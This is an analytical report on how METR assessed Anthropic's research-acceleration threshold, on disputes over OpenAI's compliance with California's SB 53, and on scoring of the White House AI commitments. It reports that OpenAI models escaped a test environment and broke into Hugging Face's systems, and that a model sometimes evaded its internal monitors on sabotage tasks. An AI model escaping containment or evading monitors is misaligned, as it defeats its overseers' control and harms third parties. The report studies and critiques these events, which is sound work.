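These numbers are easy to confuse, because several of them are close to two.

| Speed-up | What it is |
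|---|---|
| Just below 2 | Anthropic's central estimate in the private August report |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in that private report, according to Brinsa |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR's estimate from the AECI index |
| 1.4 | METR's estimate with other developers' models included |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR's overall judgement, based on all the evidence it saw |

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

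The 80 percent figure could affect the verdict. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, and the speed-up from AI is 2 divided by 1.2, or only about 1.7. Anthropic's first baseline is the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. On a strict reading, that is 1.2 times the old rate, so Anthropic would fall short of the threshold and would need an overall speed-up of about 2.7 to reach it. On a looser reading, the baseline is the old rate, and the 80 percent matters only for the second condition, which it easily satisfies. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, read the policy and METR's findings and gave a personal view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

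METR's measurement also doesn't exactly match the threshold. The policy refers to overall capabilities, but METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks with clear answers, and models may be improving more slowly at work that is harder to grade. METR's baseline rate might also be too high, if AI was already helping by 2025, or too low, if Anthropic once sustained a faster rate over three generations of models.

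### An interval on both sides of two

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 extends well below and well above two, so Anthropic could be far from the threshold or could have passed it some time ago. This evidence proves neither that Anthropic crossed the threshold nor that it didn't. As with 6 wrong answers in a test of 100, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof.

The AECI estimate's interval runs from about 79 percent to about 147 percent of the estimate. If later measurements had the same relative uncertainty, any estimate between about 1.4 and 2.5 would leave the result undecided, because its interval would include two.

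More data would only partly narrow this zone. The 95 percent interval covers random variation in the scores but not the choice of which models to include, and that choice alone moved the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR arrived at the wider range of 1.3 to 3 by judgement.

Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how to decide such a case, including how probable a doubling has to be, which index to use or how to treat an interval. The condition about causes needs only to be "plausible", but Anthropic determines the standard for the doubling itself. The August statement and METR's review could therefore both be defensible. Anthropic reported that its best estimate was below the threshold, while METR reported that the evidence couldn't rule out that the threshold had been crossed.

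### What staff surveys can show

Companies can also ask their researchers how much AI helps them. This is quick, and the researchers know things about their own work that no benchmark measures. But METR found that Anthropic's February survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

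It can also be hard to tell what a reported gain means. Anthropic reported that one of its Mythos models made employees about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests one clear interpretation, that Anthropic would be as happy as it is now without any AI assistance if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour. Its author thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

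Even a true fourfold gain wouldn't double progress. Cotra explains this with a simple model in which researchers need both time to think and computing power for experiments, and the two are equally important. If AI multiplies the researchers' labour by L and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, algorithms improve √L times as fast. In Anthropic's example, algorithms account for half of all progress and training compute for the other half, so

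speed-up in progress = (1 + √L) / 2

A fourfold gain in labour speeds up research by a factor of only 1.5, and doubling the pace takes a ninefold gain. Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining a doubled pace for several months might require a gain of around tenfold.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain from the company's internal models. The formula converts this into a speed-up of 2.2, before allowing for harder ideas. That fits METR's estimate well, but the agreement is weak evidence because it is quite possible for self-reports to overestimate the gain by a factor of two. In that case, the true gain would be sixfold and the speed-up about 1.7, which is below the threshold of two.

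### What Anthropic redacted

METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

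Anthropic's reason makes sense, because if rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing a detailed account of how one company achieved it could spread the danger. But the same information is valuable to competitors, so Anthropic would have a commercial motive to hide it even if it posed no danger. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed to a particular redaction.

Outsiders can check some of the case. The policy and its changelog are public, so anyone can see how the threshold moved and compare the benchmark scores of released models. But Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a different explanation: one sudden jump with the first Mythos model and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The scores of internal models make that explanation hard to believe, but outsiders can't rerun those tests because they don't have access to the models.

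The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. Cotra reports that METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI are redacted, and Mowshowitz says the analysis of what might slow it down is redacted too, so readers have to trust METR on both points. Full access wouldn't remove all doubt, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's are very uncertain about how to combine it. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report.

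### Evaluators inside the companies

METR had very different levels of access when it checked Anthropic's work in 2026. Before the release of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received benchmark scores and a questionnaire, interviewed one employee and had access to the model for ten business days. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the August report, on the danger of AI systems sabotaging people's work, and is based only on the report's internal version.

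| METR's work | What it could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Check of Mythos 5.1 before release | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview, ten days with the model | Could review and edit the summary, which METR then approved |
| Review of the section on sabotage | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact anything non-public; removed most of the key evidence |

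METR had the strongest basis for its conclusions in the deepest of these investigations, but those conclusions are also the hardest for readers to check. This is partly unavoidable, because an evaluator who sees more confidential information has more to redact. Lorica points out that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would get broader access, similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compared the METR employees to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is generous, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation.

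OpenAI chose a different design. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Broad access is better suited to a question like the factor of two, where the evidence is scattered across benchmark data, computing records and conversations with staff. An evaluator with a fixed scope may not be able to follow a surprising result into another department. But four organisations with different methods can catch mistakes that one would miss, while Anthropic's arrangement relies heavily on METR's judgement. Delays would matter more here than for most tests. Anthropic went from "may imminently meet" the threshold to having met it in about a week, so a report held back for a few months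 could be out of date when it is published.

### Early warning or proof

METR calls Anthropic's limit an "early warning threshold", and the words "or expect" make it one. Because the AECI estimate is uncertain, being sure of a doubling would mean waiting until measured progress was about 2.5 times as fast as before. Collecting the data would also take time, and a company that waited for a full year of results at twice the old rate would make what used to be two years of progress before it responded.

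That delay would be especially harmful if the acceleration compounds. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Such extrapolations often fail, but a threshold meant to give people time to prepare should allow for the possibility that this one holds.

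The right amount of evidence depends on how bad each mistake would be. The AECI interval, treated as a rough spread of probabilities, gives about a 40 percent chance that the index is rising more than twice as fast as before. In that case, it makes sense to treat the threshold as met if missing a real crossing would be more than one and a half times as bad as a false alarm. That is almost certainly true if the response is what Anthropic plans, such as better security and logging. People would disagree much more about how bad each mistake would be if the response were a long pause in development.

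The main argument against the early trigger is that nobody can check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. Anthropic's policy sets no time limit for the expected doubling and no minimum probability, so a company could expect a doubling within ten years and declare the threshold met today, or expect one within months and stay silent because it isn't sure. The early November filing shows the problem, because if Anthropic thought a doubling might be imminent, it was already close to expecting one, and the expectation alone would meet the threshold.

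Forecasts of AI progress can also be badly wrong. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. A company with similar expectations would have had no early warning, so forecasting an "expected" crossing is useful mostly as a supplement to measurement.

Anthropic could make its expectations easier to check by publishing them as forecasts, each with a date, an index and a probability, for outsiders to score later. It could also split the threshold in two. Its policy already suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, might be sensible. The first threshold could trigger a complete external review, which costs little, as soon as the evidence can't rule out a doubling. By METR's account, that point may have come by July, when the catastrophic risk was still low.

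## OpenAI's safety rules under California law

Anthropic wrote its threshold for AI-accelerated research, reworded it twice and decided for itself when it had met the threshold. California's SB 53 has since given one outsider, the state's Attorney General, the power to sue a large AI developer that breaks its own published safety rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In 2026, critics accused OpenAI three times of breaking its own rules.

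### How the law makes a company's promises binding

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies above both its compute and revenue thresholds. According to the text in AGORA's archive, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

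The law doesn't supply any of the thresholds or safeguards. If a company writes that it will test every model for 100 hours before release, testing one for only 90 hours is a violation. If it writes that it will test models "as appropriate", it is hard to say what would count as a violation.

By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident of certain kinds will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows its framework.

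The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that honestly misread its own framework might therefore escape a penalty for saying that it complied, but the text offers no such excuse for failing to comply.

Companies may change their frameworks at any time, but they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. For up to a month, outsiders could therefore be checking a company against rules it has already dropped. Only the Attorney General can sue, so a watchdog group can do little except publicise its complaint. Employees who work on the most serious risks may report violations, and the company may not punish them for it.

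Critics measured OpenAI against two documents. The older is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two capability thresholds. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards during development. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The decision also reflects "holistic judgment", so test scores alone do not determine it.

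On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as the company's framework under SB 53. The *Preparedness Framework* remains company policy, but a breach of it after that date is less clearly a breach of the law.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but couldn't rule it out because the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests.

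The *Preparedness Framework* requires several responses for models that are High in cybersecurity, including "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. These safeguards protect the company from its own model, which might deceive staff or sabotage research.

The dispute is about the phrase "in conjunction with" in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. There OpenAI warns that a model able to bypass its controls could undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a cyberattack.

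The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the safeguards. OpenAI replied that they are necessary only for a model that also has long-range autonomy. As logical conditions, the two readings are:

- **Midas Project:** if a model is High in cybersecurity AND in large-scale internal use, OpenAI needs the safeguards.
- **OpenAI:** if a model is High in cybersecurity AND in large-scale internal use AND has long-range autonomy, OpenAI needs the safeguards.

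They differ only when the model lacks autonomy or nobody knows whether it has it.

| Does a High model in large-scale internal use have long-range autonomy? | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safeguards needed | Safeguards needed |
| No | Safeguards needed | No safeguards needed |
| Nobody knows | Safeguards needed | Depends on who has to prove it |

The two sides disagree much less about what OpenAI had in place. The company had been monitoring its internal coding models for five months, but only after the fact. It acknowledged in the system card that this would not be enough for a formal report on internal safeguards, so on the Midas Project's reading the verdict is probably "not met".

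That reading also fits the text better. The line about safeguards has no condition about autonomy. Elsewhere, under long-range autonomy, the framework suggests a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capabilities in a tracked category. It also lists a lack of autonomous capability among the arguments a company could make in such a report. This suggests that a company whose model can't act alone should say so in the report rather than skip it.

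OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework, though. Staff are supposed to choose safeguards by first working out how a harm could happen. If the harm requires autonomy and the model has none, no safeguards against it are needed. The column that lists the safeguards is also headed "guidelines", which is a weak word for requirements.

In practice, the readings differ mostly in the burden of proof. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI has to show that its model is safe to use widely inside the company, perhaps by showing that it lacks autonomy. Under OpenAI's reading, the duty doesn't begin until someone finds that the model has autonomy. OpenAI used opposite presumptions in the same system card, treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that out, but as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of any.

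The company also had no good way to look for such evidence. It admitted that it lacked robust tests and thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Without a threshold, outsiders can't check a conclusion drawn from these proxies.

Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks. OpenAI took this as a sign of better long-term autonomy, although one success in 16 attempts was enough for a pass. A US government team found that the model kept making progress on difficult security work after tens of hours. But it solved none of the problems in one planning test by the security company Irregular, and in other challenges it sometimes gave up or asked for hints after Irregular had told it not to.

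*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's full reply. A spokesperson said that the company was confident it complied with SB 53, and that both the proxy tests and its own experts had found no long-range autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI had called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, responded, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

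OpenAI published the clarification in the same document that announced the first model to which the rule applied, and that timing is a problem even if its account of what it meant is true. Drafts and emails from 2025 could show whether OpenAI intended the extra condition when it wrote the rule, and the Attorney General could demand them. A court would still have to decide whether a private intention counts when the public had only the published words. It might also have to decide what "large-scale" means, because OpenAI never defined it.

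### Whether a model had reached Critical

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that several safety experts thought the incident showed OpenAI had a model at the Critical threshold. If so, the *Preparedness Framework* would have required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards.

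A model meets the definition of Critical if it satisfies either of two conditions. A zero-day exploit attacks software through a flaw that its makers don't yet know about.

| Wording | Did the July incident satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| **Condition 1** | |
| "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits" | Yes |
| "of all severity levels" | Unclear |
| "in many hardened real-world critical systems" | Doubtful, from a single incident |
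| "without human intervention" | Apparently |
| **Condition 2** | |
| "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" | Probably, if the strategy was novel |
| "against hardened targets" | Probably, but OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" |
| "given only a high level desired goal" | Probably, since the models' assigned task was a test |

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a plain reading made the models Critical. But he also said the phrase "of all severity levels" might let OpenAI avoid that conclusion. The flaws the models used might not have been serious enough, and OpenAI could require proof that a model can exploit the most severe kind, such as those that give an attacker deep control of an operating system.

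A single incident could not easily meet the first condition, because "all" and "many" refer to a whole range of flaws and systems, and a break-in is evidence only about the few that the model attacked. The second condition is much easier to meet, because one successful attack of the right kind shows that a model can do it. Johnston's doubt about severity doesn't apply to this condition. Anyone arguing that it wasn't met would have to dispute "novel" or "hardened", and two experts could disagree about whether either word fits the same attack.

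OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report. In August, it said that earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", had been assessed at High, but it did not name the unreleased model involved in the incident. Classifying that model and giving the reasons would do more to settle the question than further argument about Sol.

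The incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston argued that models able to act alone for days plainly had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI needed misalignment safeguards even under its own reading. That seems right, unless a test run doesn't count as "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring hadn't covered all the training and other runs in which models used tools.

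SB 53 covers less of this than one might expect. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI had by then designated as its framework under the law, has three risk tiers for cyberattacks. The top tier repeats the definition of Critical almost word for word but leaves out the promise to halt. It is also unclear whether the company had to report the incident to the state as a "critical safety incident". Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls can count without any injury, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

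### The partial pause and the Astra designation

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, a forthcoming model that was not involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

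OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks after the July incident. It held back its largest planned training run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model met the Critical threshold, the first to do so. GPT-6 Astra went on sale two days later.

Experts had tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working exploits, including some that gave it the deepest level of control. This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, though two systems are not obviously "many". OpenAI didn't specify which of the two conditions Astra had met. Its short summary of the threshold mentioned many well-protected systems but left out the wording on severity, so OpenAI may not require the flaws to be severe. Astra could exploit very serious flaws,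 so its designation doesn't show how OpenAI would treat a model that could exploit only milder ones.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on when the promise took effect. If it took effect with the formal designation on 1 September, there was little left to halt, because the company had already specified its safeguards and restarted the big run. If it took effect on 7 August, OpenAI did not halt development completely, but it could argue that the work that continued met the new requirements. The worst case for OpenAI is that the unreleased model in the July incident was already Critical, because the promise would then have taken effect before the company had worked out those requirements.

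The rule is part of the problem. It ends the halt once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and "specified" could mean either written down or put into effect. (A separate rule requires working safeguards during development.) The halt rule also doesn't address models that might be Critical, although a careful company will usually suspect that a model is Critical before confirming it. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it still described the update as future work.

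Still, the pause was a real response to a possible crossing. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It reported substantial costs and estimated that monitoring alone used about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also encrypted copies of the model, required alignment tests before internal use and gave staff the power to stop suspicious work. But a reader who took the promise to "halt further development" literally would have expected all training of the model to stop.

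### The missing risk tiers

In September, the Midas Project made a complaint that anyone can begin to check online. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four kinds of risk, most with tiers from 1 to 3: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that no tier appeared in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

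A reader can establish this by looking through three public documents, without measuring the model's autonomy or deciding whether a target was "hardened". OpenAI can't have confidential evidence about whether a word appears on a public page. A missing bias audit in New York is harder to interpret, because the employer may not be using a covered tool. OpenAI, by contrast, acknowledges that the California law applies to it and names the company responsible for complying.

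It is harder to show that leaving out the tiers breaks a promise. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which is weaker than the commitment Forlini describes, to assign a tier in each category. OpenAI also promised to publish details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting", but did not explicitly promise to publish the tier. A defender of the company could therefore accept everything the Midas Project found and still deny a violation.

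OpenAI did publish results under the *Preparedness Framework*, and some of them can stand in for the missing tiers.

| Risk in the newer framework | Tiers | Closest rating in the *Preparedness Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 3 | High resembles Tier 2, and Critical resembles Tier 3 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3 | The same for chemical and biological weapons; no rating for the others |
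| Harmful manipulation | None yet | None |
| Loss of control | 3, mostly "exploratory" | Only for AI that improves itself |

For cyberattacks, the omission matters little, because someone who knows that Astra is Critical can work out that it belongs in Tier 3. The omission matters most for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can "reliably evade detection" when checked by a variety of methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In Astra's system card, OpenAI reported that the model could sometimes evade its internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks when testers asked it to. It is unclear whether this places Astra in Tier 2 or whether "sometimes" keeps it in Tier 1. OpenAI had the evidence, and an answer would have told readers how seriously the company took that evidence.

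OpenAI wrote, without qualification, that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. This gives the Midas Project a better argument than the missing label does. If OpenAI made no such estimate for Astra, it didn't follow its framework. If it made one, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the assessment and the results. OpenAI's best defence would be that the system card's long discussion of alignment and monitoring is that summary under a different heading. The law allows a company to put its summary in a system card and doesn't prescribe a heading.

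OpenAI's public reply was more general. A spokesperson told Forlini that the company was "confident" in its compliance, and described the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements. This doesn't answer the question of where the loss-of-control results are. OpenAI could end the dispute by pointing to a page it had published by each release date. Otherwise, the Attorney General could request the internal assessments to find out whether they exist.

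Even a clear violation would cost OpenAI little. If each of the three releases counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The law doesn't specify how to count violations, so a prosecutor might argue that each missing assessment is a separate one.

### What the Attorney General has done

In February, the California Attorney General's Office refused to confirm or deny that it was investigating the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex. It became more open after the Hugging Face incident. The office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) reports that it began a formal investigation of the incident and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that the office wanted more details about the security of the company's models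 and the risks they pose.

California sued OpenAI on 15 November. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (Scripps News, 2026) also mentions deceptive safety claims.

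A court could decide claims like these without interpreting "in conjunction with" or ruling on the missing tiers. But the lawsuit could produce evidence relevant to the earlier complaints, such as how OpenAI classified the unreleased model and what its staff thought the rules required.

### Whether the law rewards vague promises

A company can try to avoid penalties under SB 53 by promising as little as possible in the document it publishes to comply with the law. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues from the Midas Project's perspective that this is already happening. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, which Gallagher calls much thinner than the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary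 policy. OpenAI's promise to halt at Critical is likewise absent from the document it designated for California.

Violations of precise rules are easier to detect. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released a programming model that scored 71.9 percent. The company replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for programming. If xAI had promised only to keep dishonesty "acceptably low", nobody could have shown a conflict from the score alone.

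The law may also discourage caution about capabilities. OpenAI attracted the February complaint because it chose to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being sure the model had reached that level. A company that assumed in the same situation that its model was below High would have avoided the question of misalignment safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has described "enormous" pressure under such rules to declare that models lack the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions because of it.

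These frameworks were already vague before SB 53 became law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, said that the High threshold for cybersecurity "sounds pretty vague" and that the biological threshold was unclear about whether a model would have to enable 0.01 percent of novices to make a weapon or all of them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored several companies' documents on four dimensions, and the median on each was between 16 and 21 percent. It also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires companies to give a justification, but a weak one would meet the requirement.

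The reply to Gallagher is that loose wording also carries risks. Critics can choose the stricter reading, as they did in February, and so can a prosecutor. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it. A safety framework isn't a contract, but a judge might apply the same reasoning when a company alone chose the words. A promise that sounds firm but means little could also violate SB 53's separate ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A precise rule about autonomy would have left OpenAI somewhat less freedom in 2025, but it would have prevented the dispute in 2026.

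This reply works best against ambiguous promises and much less well against openly empty ones, such as a commitment to assess risks "as appropriate", because hardly anyone could claim to have been misled by them. For empty promises, Gallagher wants minimum standards and independent checks, as in financial auditing, where companies don't write the accounting rules that auditors hold them to. Gallagher also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers the law's flexibility a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to define the best standards.

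OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers train and test their models, as well as stronger security. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, warned that such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that can't afford them, but thought they might be necessary anyway.

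A middle position exists between Gallagher's and Ball's. OpenAI could have written, for example, that it would apply misalignment safeguards before more than 100 employees used any model it treated as High in cybersecurity, unless the model scored below a stated level on a named autonomy test. The company would still have chosen the number of employees, the test and the score. California could require every developer to write its rules in that form without setting the numbers.

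## The White House commitments scored on public evidence

Nobody could penalise AI companies for breaking the commitments they made to the White House in 2023, whereas SB 53 lets California's Attorney General penalise a company that breaks its published safety rules. For seven of the eight commitments, the companies hadn't agreed to publish anything about what they did, so anyone checking whether they had kept the commitments had to rely on what the companies chose to disclose.

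Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They intended to follow the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies.

| Commitment | Indicators | Example of an indicator |
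|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | 3 | Outside experts take part |
| Share safety information | 4 | The company shares non-public information with governments |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Only staff who need the weights can reach them |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | 2 | An existing reward program covers AI systems |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | Images carry a watermark or a record of their origin |
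| Report publicly on models | 7 | The company reports its safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 4 | The company takes steps to protect children |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | The company supports AI training for students and workers |

### From a promise to a score

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the companies promised to protect the weights. Wang and colleagues made each of the commitment's three parts an indicator with its own standard of evidence.

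| What the company promised | Evidence that earns the point | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a secure environment | Controls that specifically protect weights | General good practice in cloud security |
| Run a program to detect threats from insiders | A program that covers the company's own models or AI services | A plan to start one |
| Limit access to staff whose jobs require it | Limits on access to the weights | Limits on access to data and code |

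A company scored 1 on an indicator if its published documents showed that it had done what the indicator required, and 0 otherwise. OpenAI had described secure research environments and a service that controls access to its weights, but the researchers found nothing about insider threats, so it scored two out of three. Anthropic also scored two. It was the only company to mention an insider program, but it lost the point for access because its documents described access controls without tying them to weights. Meta had written that it intended to detect insider threats but gave no evidence of having started, and it scored zero on all three. Nvidia sells these kinds of security services, but it also scored zero because it hadn't clearly disclosed using them for its own models.

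The researchers accepted only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored news reports and leaks. They searched by hand and used an AI search tool to find more documents. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. If each had given a 1 about half the time, they would have agreed on half the scores by chance, so this agreement is only moderate. The whole team settled the other 117 scores by discussion, an average of about seven of the 30 scores for each company. Each score is worth 3.3 percentage points.

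### The results

| Signed | Scores, in percent |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83.3, Anthropic 80.0, Google 76.7, Microsoft 73.3, Amazon 66.7, Meta 66.7, Inflection 36.7 |
| September 2023 | IBM 53.3, Nvidia 50.0, Salesforce 50.0, Cohere 43.3, and Adobe, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI 36.7 each |
| July 2024 | Apple 13.3 |

Wang and colleagues report an overall average of 53.3 percent in the published paper's results, 54 percent in its abstract, and 52 percent in an earlier version. They don't explain the differences, which are too small to affect any conclusion.

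The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent and 11 companies at zero. The results section of the published paper gives this average as 22.9 percent. The discrepancy seems to come from Palantir. The researchers' detailed tables give it full marks on weights by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models, but the main text lists it among the 11 companies at zero. The companies earned 8 of 48 possible points, or 17 percent, if Palantir gets zero, and 11 points, or 22.9 percent, if it gets full marks. The same three points move the overall average by 0.6 percentage points, which may explain part of the difference between the versions.

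Every company had reported what its models could do, which also helps sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers decided it covered only what AI can do, not its nature, limits and effects. A more lenient scorer could easily have given both companies the point.

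Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0 percent and the September group 44.6 percent. The July group had only two more months to publish evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that its business practices fit the commitments better. Inflection's score supports this, since it signed in July but scored below the September average. The other six July signatories are all large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. One company is weak evidence, but signing date probably matters less than company type. Apple's low score is harder to interpret because it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

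The six members of the Forum averaged 74.4 percent and the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because membership alone earned two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that shares information about risks. Those two points could account for up to 6.7 of the 33.7 percentage points.

### What a zero means

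A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise or kept it without telling anyone, or the promise may be too vague to tell what keeping it would involve. Missing bias audits in New York are ambiguous for a similar reason.

A zero is weaker evidence that a company broke its promise if companies that keep the promise rarely publish proof. Suppose 80 of 100 companies run a program to detect insider threats, but only 8 of them describe it in public, because details could help a thief. The other 72 score zero, along with the 20 that have no program. So about 78 percent of the companies that score zero have kept the promise.

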